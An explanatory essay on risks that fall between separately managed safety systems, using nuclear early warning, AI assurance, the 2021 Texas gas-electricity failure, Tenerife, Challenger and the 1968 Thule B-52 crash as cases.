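# Risks between separately managed safety systems: nuclear command, AI assurance and space security

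## How risks arise between separately managed safety systems

A safety domain, such as civil aviation or nuclear power, is a set of systems whose dangers one community manages, with its own rules, tests and authorities. People who spend a career on one kind of hazard come to know it well, and the public knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. A compound threat is a danger that arises only when events or systems in two or more domains combine. The weakness of separate management is that such a threat may be missing from every domain's list of hazards, because no single community sees enough of it to include it.

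The problem has become pressing in nuclear command, AI assurance and space security. Satellites give nuclear forces their first warning of an attack and carry some of their orders, and armed forces are starting to use AI to analyse satellite data. The institutions responsible for these domains are older than such connections. *Converging Risks* (2026), a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, describes how governments spent some seventy years treating catastrophic dangers as separate problems, each with its own specialised bodies and treaties.

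### Three domains and what each counts as failure

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. It includes early warning, which consists of the satellites and radars that detect missile launches and the process that judges whether an attack is real. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. Strategic Command runs the forces and oversees NC3, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, looks after the warheads. Nuclear surety means the rules and checks meant to keep the weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. No international body inspects any state's command system. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks civil nuclear material, and the nuclear powers have only treaties, notices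 and hotlines with one another. Nuclear planners fear both that a weapon will go off without authority and that a weapon will not respond to a valid order. A change that guards against one of these failures can make the other more likely.

AI assurance means testing, documenting and monitoring an AI system to justify trust in it for a stated use. The use matters because evidence that a model is safe as an office assistant is poor evidence that it is safe in a command post. Developers do most assurance work themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary risk framework and tests some leading models by agreement with their makers, and the Defense Department evaluates the systems it buys. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties but exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Assurance fails when a system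 falls short of what its makers promised by giving wrong answers, behaving unsafely or helping a malicious user.

Space security covers the protection of satellites and their links from attack, interference and accident, and the rules for conduct in orbit. In the United States, the Space Force operates military satellites and Space Command defends them, while civilian agencies license launches and radio frequencies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, the International Telecommunication Union coordinates frequencies, and a United Nations committee drafts guidelines that nobody enforces. People who work in space security count a dead satellite, a jammed link or a cloud of debris as a failure. A satellite operator may log a jammed link as an outage even when a nuclear commander has to consider whether it is the start of an attack.

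### Five ways danger falls between domains

- Two systems may share a dependency, such as a power supply, a network or a supplier. The result can be a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or misleads several safeguards that people had counted as independent. In November 1961 one failed relay station cut US Strategic Air Command's lines to its warning radars and to the air defence headquarters at once.
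- One asset may have two missions. A satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces is a tempting target in a conventional war, and an attack on it also weakens the nuclear side. Entanglement is the term for this sharing of systems, sites or networks by nuclear and non-nuclear forces.
- People in one domain may read an action in another as a signal. In January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a Norwegian rocket on its way to study the northern lights, took it for a possible submarine-launched missile, and raised an alert that reached President Yeltsin. The worst outcome of such a mistake is inadvertent escalation, a move toward nuclear use caused by an act whose author did not intend or foresee that effect.
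- An assumption may have stopped being true. Every safety argument rests on an environment assumption, which is whatever it takes for granted about everything outside the system it covers. A military AI system trained on past conflicts, to take an example from the Federation of American Scientists, may perform poorly when a new one looks different.
- A task may belong to nobody. In April 1999 a Titan rocket left a Milstar military communications satellite in a useless orbit because of a mistyped constant in its software. Each group in the programme had supposed that some other group was testing the software with the real flight data.

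### The Tenerife collision

The standard example of separate events combining is the 1977 runway collision on Tenerife. On 27 March a bomb injured eight people in the terminal at Gran Canaria airport. The authorities closed the airport and sent its traffic to Los Rodeos, a smaller airport on the neighbouring island of Tenerife. The extra aircraft filled the parking area and blocked the taxiway, so departing airliners had to taxi along the runway. Then fog came down, and the tower had no ground radar. The captain of a KLM Boeing 747 began his take-off run without clearance while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway ahead, and two radio calls that might have stopped him drowned each other out. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other accident in aviation history.

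Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, who study risks of human extinction, use the Tenerife collision to explain what they call a compound risk. *Compound existential risk*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, defines the extreme version as an existential risk that arises from two or more distinct events, none of which need be existential by itself. Tenerife fits the pattern on a smaller scale. Closing Gran Canaria's airport was reasonable by the standards of airport security, but the harm occurred on another island and in a different field, runway safety.

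The bomb was only one cause of the collision. The two aircraft would probably have missed each other if there had been no fog, if the captain had not hurried, or if the radio calls had been clear. But the diversion removed a safeguard. Safety in fog at Los Rodeos depended on taxiing aircraft having somewhere to go other than the runway, and nobody responsible for ensuring that could protect it from a bomb on Gran Canaria.

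### A bound on the total risk

Some elementary probability makes the point general. Suppose the experts in domain i have shown that their hazard has a probability of at most e_i a year while their environment assumption A_i holds. The hazard can then come about in two circumstances. With A_i true, it contributes at most e_i. With A_i false, it contributes at most P(not A_i), because an event cannot be more likely than the circumstance it needs. Write U for harmful outcomes that are on nobody's list, and add everything up across the domains:

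P(any harm) ≤ sum of e_i + sum of P(not A_i) + P(U)

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is true even if the events are not independent, so it applies however the domains interact.

In an example with illustrative numbers, three domains each have an e_i of 1 in 10,000 a year and an assumption that fails with probability 1 in 100 a year. The first sum is 3 × 0.0001 = 0.0003 and the second is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The total is 0.0303, and the domains' own figures account for about one per cent of it. If all three communities made their systems ten times safer by their own measure, the total would drop only to 0.03003. Halving the chance that each assumption fails would reduce it to 0.0153.

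The figure 0.0303 is an upper bound on two of the three terms, not an estimate of the danger. It treats every failed assumption as a disaster. If only one failed assumption in a hundred leads to harm, the failures add 0.0003, the same as the domains' own figures, for a total of about 0.0006. The bound also counts some events more than once. The second sum includes an event three times if it breaks all three assumptions. If the assumptions only ever failed together, that sum could fall from 0.03 to 0.01, but all three safety arguments would then lapse in the same year. No one can calculate P(U) from the lists. The true total may be far below 0.0303 or, if the lists omit enough, above it.

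A compound threat can enter this sum by two routes. Trouble in one domain can break an assumption that another relies on and cause a hazard the second domain already knew about, as at Tenerife, or the combination can produce an outcome that belongs in U. A domain's own safety figure gives no information about either route.

### Why organisations miss such risks

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner compared the official inquiries into three disasters and found a long "incubation stage" in each. Warning signs accumulated unnoticed while institutions held to rigid beliefs, focused on decoy problems, dismissed complaints from outsiders and mishandled information. One of his cases was the level-crossing crash at Hixon, Staffordshire, which killed eleven people in January 1968. A road transporter carrying a 120-ton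 transformer was moving slowly over a new automatic crossing that gave 24 seconds' warning of a train, far less than such a load needed to get clear. The railway knew the warning time and the haulage crew knew their speed, but nobody put the two facts together. Turner also noticed that inquiry recommendations tend to reduce a messy problem to a tidy one that the organisations can absorb, which may well describe the last disaster better than the next.

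The American sociologist Charles Perrow attributed accidents to the structure of the systems in which they occur. He developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the theory's two main terms before criticising how Perrow used them. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between components that operators cannot see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly alters the others. In a system with both properties, small failures combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone can understand what is happening. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable and concluded that people should not build systems of this kind where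 an accident would be catastrophic.

His example of Lake Peigneur in Louisiana is relevant here because the parties belonged to different industries. In 1980 an oil rig crew on the lake drilled into a salt mine underneath it. The lake drained into the mine within seven hours, and the canal that had connected it to the Gulf of Mexico flowed backwards over a 150-foot waterfall. Nobody died. According to the online encyclopaedia article *Normal Accidents*, the operators understood none of the links between their systems and communicated poorly, and afterwards each blamed the others instead of examining the system as a whole.

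Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but reject his fatalism. They argue that he considered only redundancy as an engineering remedy, meaning more backups and safety devices. He was right that these add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also simplify a system or loosen its couplings. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A rival school of researchers had cited air traffic control as proof that good organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems safely, but Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it.

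This gives some support to keeping safety domains apart, if the separation is real. Air traffic sectors are physically distant from each other, whereas the boundaries between nuclear command, AI assurance and space security are mostly administrative, and the equipment on either side of them is increasingly interconnected.

Administrative divisions can also hide the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who worked on the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, calls this structural secrecy in her chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). It can happen without anyone deliberately withholding information. Before the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, its booster seals had been suffering damage for years. The engineers closest to the seals judged each instance acceptable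 and passed that judgement upward. NASA had a four-tier review to challenge such assessments, but the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their data. On the eve of the launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by teleconference, but no one told the safety staff about the call. The contractor's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F, and all seven crew members died.

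Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, reports from her archival work that managers followed every NASA launch decision rule, both in the years before the *Challenger* launch and on the night they decided to go ahead, although many people concluded that they had broken the rules. The reforms that followed left much of the structure in place. The presidential commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA set up the office but let each of its centres keep a safety organisation that reported to the centre's own director and was funded by the activities it was supposed to check. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, NASA lost *Columbia* after a similar history of damage that engineers had come to regard as normal.

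All of that happened inside one agency, where the safety staff could in principle have asked to see the data. Secrecy laws and commercial contracts may prevent staff from even asking for data held by another agency.

In 1987 the French work psychologist Jacques Leplat described a steelworks where accidents kept happening at the boundary between the blast-furnace and transport departments. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the furnace was broken, and it went unrepaired because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the critics of Perrow mentioned above, used his observation in her own account of accidents, which treats safety as a matter of control. She distinguishes boundary areas, where two controllers' responsibilities meet and a necessary action may go undone, from overlap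 areas, where two controllers act on the same process and may give it conflicting commands. Both problems can occur without any component failing. Her method for finding such conflicts in advance has since spread through several industries.

Turner, Perrow and Vaughan all started from disasters and worked backwards, and Vaughan warns that danger signs look much clearer in retrospect than they did to the people involved. None of the three counted the organisations that had the same faults but never had an accident. Their work gives good reason to think that organisations miss compound threats, but almost no information about how often this leads to accidents.

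### How much attention interactions deserve

People who study global catastrophes disagree about whether to shift effort from single hazards to the interactions between them. Some arguments for doing so come from inside the nuclear field. *Catastrophic risks are converging* (PIRA Inc., 2023) is an essay by a former Sandia National Laboratories specialist who left out of frustration with the field's insularity. It opens with an admired colleague who believed that scientists had debunked nuclear winter, the theory that a nuclear war would cool the climate and cause famine, in the 1980s. Climate models have improved greatly since then, and reputable scientists now widely accept the theory's basic premise. Nuclear specialists who do not follow climate science can be decades out of date about the effects of nuclear weapons.

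The harm a hazard does depends partly on how exposed people are to it and how well they can cope, which a list of hazards leaves out. A modest shock can do great damage if it spreads through connected systems, as the failure of some American mortgages did in 2008. Looking for weak points can reveal problems that a ranking of hazards would miss. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study how islands would survive a global catastrophe, noticed that New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and that the country has closed its only oil refinery. A government could do something about this weakness, even though refineries do not feature in rankings of threats to humanity.

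Critics usually accept that interactions exist but dispute their priority. They argue that the direct effects of the worst hazards are larger and that there is clear work to do on them. If a company loses control of a very capable AI system, the harm does not depend on a second event, and research on controlling such systems is the obvious remedy. Indirect chains have no natural end, and an analyst who follows third- and fourth-order effects may produce an account that no one else can check, whereas errors in a simple model are easy to find. Interactions also do not always make things worse. Smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet, while a sudden halt to solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to lower temperatures) would warm it, so the combined effect on temperature might be milder than that of either alone.

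Much of this dispute depends on how often an environment assumption fails and how often its failure leads to harm. Where the product of these two rates is small compared with a domain's own risk, working directly on that risk is the better choice and studying interactions is a distraction. This may be true of loss of control over AI. The argument for direct work applies much less well to nuclear early warning. Managers of early warning systems dread a launch on a false alarm, and the information behind any alarm arrives through satellites, networks and software that other communities help to maintain. Both sides want to keep specialists. The PIRA Inc. essay accepts that the known risks are distinct and need their own methods, and recommends only that specialists be able to read one another's work.

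### What AI adds

*Converging Risks* is the fullest recent attempt to apply this thinking to AI. It draws on 18 months of roundtables, involving more than 300 people, that the Federation of American Scientists held with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI and paid for the project. The study uses a formula familiar in national security, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and warns that the three factors are not independent. AI can raise all three together by making an attacker more capable, adding opaque components to the defender's systems and leaving less time to catch mistakes.

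Several of the study's findings describe risks that fall between domains. Military AI relies on commercial cloud services, electricity and outside data, so a cyberattack on a power grid could also disable surveillance or decision-support systems without attacking them directly. Bad data can be very hard to trace to its supplier. Different parts of the armed forces test systems with different metrics and against different threats, so no one has a view of the whole. Responsibility is also split, because a system's builders and users often work for different organisations. The Federation of American Scientists cites the February 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Defense Department over how the military could use Anthropic's models.

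The study also describes how a conflict could spread from one domain to another. AI choosing targets for a conventional strike might pick a sensor or command post that also serves nuclear forces, and the other side could mistake the strike for an attempt to disarm it. Faster analysis increases this danger because leaders who expect quick answers may feel pressed to act before anyone has checked the analysis. Safety practices from well-run hazardous industries may not transfer easily to AI, because those industries developed them inside single, tightly controlled organisations, while AI systems are spread across many.

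The study describes many ways in which one of the bound's environment assumptions could fail, but it does not try to calculate how likely any of them is. Its worst cases are meant as stress tests. It concludes that, for now, AI is speeding up familiar kinds of harm more than creating new ones. The evidence is limited because, according to the study, there are few if any real cases of AI-supported decisions in a nuclear or near-nuclear crisis.

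## Texas, February 2021: gas and electricity fail together

In February 2021 Winter Storm Uri, a long spell of extreme cold, forced the operators of the Texas power grid to black out millions of homes. Power stations were short of natural gas, gas facilities were short of electricity, and a different state agency was responsible for each industry. Federal investigators could question the companies and collect their operating data, whereas people who study nuclear false alarms have to argue about what might have happened, because those alarms never led to disaster. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, published their findings that November in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

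### Two industries, two regulators

The Railroad Commission of Texas, despite its name, regulates oil and gas, and the state's Public Utility Commission regulates electricity. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a non-profit company that answers to the Public Utility Commission, runs the grid that serves about 90 per cent of the state's demand. ERCOT can order a blackout to protect the grid, but local utilities carry it out.

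Electricity planners assumed that gas would arrive. Their winter forecasts counted gas-fired plants at full capacity even when the plants had no firm contracts, which guarantee fuel or space in a pipeline. FERC and NERC found that only 29 per cent of the gas-fired units that failed in the storm had firm contracts for both. Gas companies seem to have assumed that the power would stay on. Many of their wells and processing plants run on grid electricity. Utilities try to spare "critical loads" such as hospitals in a blackout, but most of the gas production and processing facilities the investigators surveyed did not have that status. The application form excluded "field services", which may have deterred gas producers from applying. ERCOT did not foresee that a blackout would reduce the gas supply.

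Each industry's plans therefore rested on an environment assumption about the other, and neither regulator oversaw both.

### How the shortage fed itself

Gas wells began to fail around 7 February. Gas comes out of the ground with water, which can freeze and block the wellhead. Icy roads kept crews from trucking away waste water, and a well shuts down automatically when its tanks are full. Some companies closed wells early to protect them. Processing plants and pipelines then had less gas to deliver, and some power stations lost their fuel. At the same time, ice on turbine blades was stopping wind farms. For the first week ERCOT still had enough generation to meet demand.

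The second week was much colder. At 8 p.m. on 14 February demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts (MW), and during the night power stations failed in quick succession. An American grid runs at 60 hertz, and its frequency drops when demand exceeds supply. If the frequency stays too low, generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage. ERCOT ordered the first cut to customers' supply, of 1,000 MW, at 1:20 a.m., then another, but more plants failed. The operators had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting as well, a loss that could have blacked out the whole grid. The frequency stayed dangerously low for more than four minutes before it recovered.

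The cuts saved the grid, but they also switched off gas facilities that lacked critical status. Those facilities produced less gas, so power stations received less fuel, which worsened the shortage that had made the cuts necessary. By 7 p.m. on 15 February the cuts had reached 20,000 MW, enough to supply roughly 5 million homes. At its lowest, Texas gas output was 70 per cent below the January average.

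Utilities normally spread a blackout by switching districts off in turn, but this time the cuts were too large. ERCOT's rules reserve at least a quarter of demand for automatic emergency disconnection, and hospitals and other critical customers are also exempt, so too few circuits were left to rotate. Some households went without power for four days.

Direct contact between the industries helped in places. In the Southwest Power Pool, the grid to the north, two transmission operators contacted gas companies during the storm and either kept power on to their circuits or confirmed that the companies had generators on site. Another operator, with many oil and gas wells on its rural lines, cut power to some of them and heard no concerns about the gas supply.

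### The toll

Across Texas and its neighbours, 1,045 generating units suffered 4,124 outages, partial losses of output or failures to start. ERCOT alone had an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity unavailable for more than two days, almost half its record winter demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. Burst pipes and stopped pumps led to boil-water orders covering over 14 million people. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the state at $80 billion to $130 billion.

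The state health department's final count was 246 deaths. According to Insurance Journal (2022), the department attributed 161 to hypothermia, 25 to existing illnesses that the storm made worse (for example by interrupting dialysis or oxygen treatment), 22 to dangerous roads and 19 to carbon monoxide poisoning. Most of the rest were from fires and injuries. Other estimates are much higher. The Texas Tribune (2022) notes that when the official tally stood at 151, BuzzFeed reported that the true number was probably four or five times as large, or about 600 to 750. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, cites an estimate of more than 700. The official figure is probably too low, since it includes only deaths that somebody connected to the storm. But it covers all the storm's effects, and some people, such as the 22 who died on the roads, might have died even if the power had stayed on.

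### How much the loop explains

Most of the outages had simpler causes than the loop between gas and electricity. FERC and NERC attribute 44.2 per cent of outages across the whole region, by number, to frozen equipment at power stations. In ERCOT, the share was about 48 per cent. Across the region, mechanical or electrical faults, which became more common as the temperature fell, caused a further 21 per cent, and shortages of natural gas caused 27.3 per cent. In 81 per cent of the freezing failures, the temperature was still above the minimum that owners had said the unit was designed to withstand.

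Cold and ice also directly caused most of the fall in gas production (58 per cent), while loss of electricity caused 23.5 per cent. The loop accounts for only part of that 23.5 per cent, because the storm was bringing down power lines while utilities were switching off circuits. The investigators could not separate the two causes. The timing also limits how much the loop can explain, because 60 per cent of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel had failed or lost output before ERCOT ordered any cuts.

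As a rough estimate, if fuel shortages at power stations were proportional to lost gas production, loss of electricity at gas facilities would account for about 6 per cent of the generator outages (0.273 × 0.235 ≈ 0.064), and deliberate blackouts for only part of that. The true share could be larger, because outages differ in size and length and one cause can turn into another. According to E&E News' *Documents show major gaps in Texas gas inspections*, when the municipal power plant in Denton ran out of gas, some of its equipment froze while idle and was harder to restart once the fuel came back.

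ERCOT's isolation also contributed to the shortage, because its grid is almost separate from the rest of the country and can import little more than 1,000 MW. The grid operator to the east, which was also short of power, imported nearly 13,000 MW from its neighbours. At their worst moments, it and the Southwest Power Pool cut off a combined 3,418 MW of customer demand, for hours rather than days.

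Texas is good evidence that two separately managed systems can make each other's failures worse, but not that this feedback can cause a disaster by itself. The one-way dependence of power stations on gas did far more harm than the feedback. A regulator concerned only with electricity could have prevented many of the outages by making power companies insulate their equipment.

### The warning of 2011

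A cold spell in February 2011 had already caused blackouts in Texas. That August, FERC and NERC published a report naming frozen wells, icy roads and the blackouts themselves as the three main causes of the fall in gas production. The report documented the feedback loop between gas and electricity failures nearly ten years before Uri. Argonne National Laboratory's *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (2021) describes the 2021 failures as "extremely similar" to those of 2011, January 2014 and December 1989.

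The 2011 recommendations were voluntary. In 2021 the investigators found that over 40 per cent of the power plant owners and operators they questioned in ERCOT and the grid to its east had not adopted specific measures from the 2011 report or from NERC's later winter guideline. FERC could describe the problems at the gas wells but had no power to regulate them. A compound threat can therefore go unmanaged even when a community sees it, in this case because the people who saw it lacked authority over half of it and those with the authority did not act.

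### The repair

Texas passed Senate Bill 3 in June 2021. The law set up a committee of the heads of the two commissions and ERCOT to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities that power stations depend on. It required the commissions to agree on which gas facilities should count as critical. Power plants and important gas facilities had to prepare their equipment to keep running in extreme weather. The law also created a council where the gas and electricity industries meet, and required utilities to practise blackouts in summer and winter.

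The Railroad Commission introduced its gas rules slowly. It adopted its procedure for designating critical facilities in December 2021 and its weatherisation rule in the late summer of 2022, and inspectors first visited sites in December 2022. Before those inspections, it shortened the list of critical facilities by raising the production thresholds. Baker Botts' *Texas RRC Amends Rule on Critical Designation of Natural Gas Infrastructure* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the threshold rose from 15,000 to 250,000 cubic feet a day for gas wells, and from 50,000 to 500,000 for oil leases that also produce gas. The Railroad Commission confirmed in *Amendments Adopted to Rule on Critical Designation of Natural Gas Infrastructure* (2022) that facilities below the thresholds do not have to weatherise.

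The Commission defended the change by citing the output of the facilities still on the list, about 24.5 billion cubic feet a day, or 78.4 per cent of the state's gas. Running every gas-fired power station in Texas would take about 15 billion, and peak-day gas demand during Uri was about 9 billion, so the listed facilities could just cover both. But this assumes they produce normally. If their output fell by 70 per cent, as the state's did in 2021, they would produce about 7 billion.

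Companies can also apply for exceptions. Some accepted grounds are reasonable, such as a facility using all its gas on site. Another is that the electric utility has refused to treat the facility as critical, so the utility's decision can release a gas company from its duty to weatherise. Critics said that anyone could buy an exemption for $150. Wayne Christian, then chairman of the Railroad Commission of Texas, replied that the $150 was only an old application fee and that staff could turn applicants down. Power plants may request exceptions from their own rule if they document their efforts and submit a plan to comply later.

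The Texas State Auditor's Office (2025), in *An Audit Report on Critical Infrastructure Activities at the Railroad Commission*, counted 8,732 gas inspections over two winters and two violations, both at facilities with no weatherisation. Inspectors let operators decide which measures were sufficient and did not compare those measures with the Commission's own list of best practices. The Commission answered that the low number of violations showed the law was working, and that one standard could not suit more than 6,300 very different sites, but it agreed to start sending operators their inspection results. The auditors complained that nobody could tell from the inspection records how well prepared the facilities were, though they had not shown that the facilities were unprepared.

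Registration lets the utility know where a facility is and makes its power more likely to stay on, but doesn't guarantee it. Protecting more circuits also leaves fewer for rotating outages in a blackout as large as the one in 2021.

### Later winters

Texas has come through every winter storm since Uri without another grid-wide blackout. The Railroad Commission considers Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, the closest comparison, but its supporting temperature maps compare a single day of Elliott with seven days of Uri. Texas gas production averaged 24.89 billion cubic feet a day during Elliott, against 18.75 billion during Uri. Weatherisation inspections began in the same month as Elliott, so they can explain little of the difference.

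Winter Storm Fern hit in January 2026, after several years of repairs. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) records no emergency alert, no request for customers to save power and no systemwide outages, although ice on the lines caused some local ones. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview January 2026* (2026) puts peak demand at 75,572 MW, higher than the record set during Uri just before the blackouts. In September 2026 FERC published a joint review with NERC of that winter's storms nationwide. It found only moderate declines in gas production and credited better preparation, mandatory cold-weather standards for power plants and federal emergency orders. But NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, warned that the strain had brought the national system "close to the edge".

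Fern was an easier test than Uri. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) shows that temperatures at the Texas gas fields in February 2021 were the lowest since at least 2004, and experts told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Fern was much less severe. The grid had also changed in ways unrelated to gas. Batteries, which barely existed on the grid in 2021, briefly supplied more than 7,000 MW during Fern. They can cover a sudden loss of generation but usually last only a few hours, and the shortage in Uri lasted for days. Large customers also used less power. ERCOT (2026) estimates that oil and gas operations cut their demand by about 4,200 MW, possibly because companies were avoiding high prices, because wells had frozen, or both.

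Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the gas rules have helped, because Texas does not require companies to disclose which facilities they have weatherised or how those facilities perform in a storm. The evidence is better for power plants, few of which went offline during Fern. The protection of gas facilities in a blackout is still untested, because ERCOT has not had to order power cuts in any of these storms. ERCOT may have less spare capacity in future storms. It projects that peak demand will rise from about 87,000 MW in 2025 to 145,000 MW by 2031, largely because of data centres and other large industrial users.

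## Thule, 1961–1968: missile warning and armed bombers

US nuclear commanders in the 1960s worried about the kind of hidden dependence that energy planners in Texas overlooked between gas and electricity. They had three separate ways to find out whether the Soviet Union had attacked a vital radar at Thule Air Base in north-west Greenland. One was a B-52 bomber that circled overhead carrying hydrogen bombs. In January 1968 the bomber on duty caught fire and crashed near the base. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that if one of its bombs had gone off, all three channels would have indicated a Soviet attack.

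### Three ways to watch one radar

Thule was one of three sites in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, along with Clear in Alaska and, from 1963, Fylingdales in England. The radars could detect missiles coming over the Arctic and give about fifteen minutes' notice. An attacker would have wanted to disable them, and Grant (2011) notes in *The Perils of Chrome Dome* that Americans expected Thule to be at the top of the Soviet target list. If commanders lost contact with the station, they had only minutes to decide whether the cause was an attack or a fault.

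The radar ordinarily sent its reports directly to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles from Nebraska, depended on lines to NORAD and the radars. Some of these lines were commercial telephone circuits.

The second channel was the bomb alarm, which the telegraph company Western Union built for the Air Force. Its sensors sat on buildings or telephone poles around cities and bases. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, their photocells responded to the flash of a nuclear explosion but not to lightning or sunlight. The flash arrives before the blast, so a sensor could send its signal before the explosion destroyed it. Command posts saw a green light for a working sensor, yellow for one that was broken or out of contact,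 and red for a nuclear explosion. According to a declassified NORAD history, the system entered service on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the Thule and Clear radars.

SAC provided the third channel itself. From 1961 it kept a B-52 flying figures of eight above Thule at 35,000 feet, on a mission called Hard Head. If the station went off the air, the crew could report whether it was still there. The aircraft came from SAC's airborne alert, later known as Chrome Dome, which kept up to twelve armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The B-52 above Thule carried bombs only because it was part of that alert, as the crew did not need them to observe the station.

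### The false warnings of 1961, 1962 and 1965

On the night of 24 November 1961, SAC lost all its lines to NORAD and its contact with the warning radars. The bomb alarm was not yet in service. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group whose chronology of false alarms follows Sagan's book, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, faced two possible explanations. Either the enemy had attacked, or several communication routes that planners had counted as independent had failed at once. SAC alerted its bases across the United States, and B-52 crews started their engines with orders not to take off. SAC then reached the bomber near Thule by radio, and its crew called the radar station and reported that nothing had happened. The cause was an overheated motor at a Colorado relay station through which all the telephone and telegraph routes passed.

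The bomber had done what SAC wanted. Its report was real evidence because the bomber used a different technology from the telephone lines and did not depend on the relay station.

The next false warnings came during the Cuban missile crisis, when the Air Force was rushing unfinished radar stations into operation to watch for missiles from the south. On 26 October 1962 a routine Titan II test flight from Florida alarmed the radar crew at Moorestown, New Jersey, until they had plotted its course. Commanders ordered that radar sites be told of test launches in advance only after this incident. The precaution works only if the notice reaches the crew, and in 1995 notice of a Norwegian rocket launch did not reach the Russian radar crew.

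Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the Moorestown crew were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and told NORAD to expect an impact 18 miles west of Tampa at 9:02. NORAD alerted its whole command. The predicted time passed with no explosion, and Moorestown then explained the mistake. Other radars that should have covered the same area were not operating. The facility that normally told the crew when a satellite was due had been given other work for the duration of the crisis. A decision about space tracking had made an environment assumption of missile warning false, and apparently nobody had told the people who relied on it.

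That afternoon a new radar at Laredo, Texas, mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown and gave it more weight than it deserved. Moorestown did not contradict the report. By the time NORAD's commander heard of the warning, no missile had hit, and NORAD put little trust in it.

The bomb alarm, which was meant to distinguish a nuclear attack from an ordinary loss of communications, failed in November 1965 during the great power cut in the north-eastern United States. Sensors in the blacked-out area should have turned yellow, but the power cut exposed circuit errors that turned two of them, in different cities, red. This was consistent with nuclear explosions having caused the blackout. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, but the armed forces apparently did not.

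### The crash

On 21 January 1968, the B-52 on the Thule mission carried seven men and four 1.1-megaton bombs. Before take-off, one of the pilots had put foam cushions over a heating vent. Some hours into the flight the cabin was cold, so he drew extra hot air from the engines. The heater malfunctioned and the cushions caught fire.

At 3:22 p.m. Eastern time, about 90 miles from Thule, the captain reported the fire to the base and asked to land. Within five minutes the crew had emptied their extinguishers, the power had failed and smoke had hidden the instruments. They bailed out over the lights of the base. Six survived. The co-pilot, who had given up his ejection seat to the relief pilot, died. The empty aircraft flew on, turned back and hit the sea ice at 3:39 p.m., seven and a half miles west of the base. Taschner confirms in *Nuclear Weapon Accident Near Thule Air Base, Greenland*, a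 set of captions to official photographs, that the conventional explosives in all four bombs went off. The blasts scattered plutonium across the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

The crash did not cause a false warning. Thule's communications kept working, and two of the crew landed on the base and told its commander what had happened. The Air Force classed the crash as a "Broken Arrow", its term for a nuclear weapon accident that carries no risk of war. Classing it this way meant assuming that nobody would mistake the accident for an attack, which was less safe to assume at Thule than almost anywhere else.

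### If a bomb had detonated

In Sagan's counterfactual, one of the B-52's bombs produces a nuclear explosion. The blast cuts direct communications with Thule, the bomb alarm turns red, and the B-52 doesn't answer SAC's call. SAC had added the bomber to protect against a common-cause failure, but here it would have caused one. A commander might take each of the three signals as confirmation of the others, although all three had the same cause and together provided little more evidence than one.

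The scenario depends first on a nuclear yield. The explosives in this kind of bomb must go off at several points almost simultaneously to compress the nuclear core evenly. A bomb is "one-point safe" if an explosion that starts at a single point, as in a crash, cannot produce a significant nuclear yield. Official accounts stated categorically that the Thule bombs met this standard. The Air Force magazine USAF Nuclear Safety (1970) states that the design of the weapons "precluded any nuclear reaction", and a Danish scientific committee reached the same conclusion in that issue. A retired Air Force weapons technician, commenting on a declassified history of the accident, also calls a nuclear contribution impossible. But the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's chronology maintains that nobody could guarantee one-point safety at the time.

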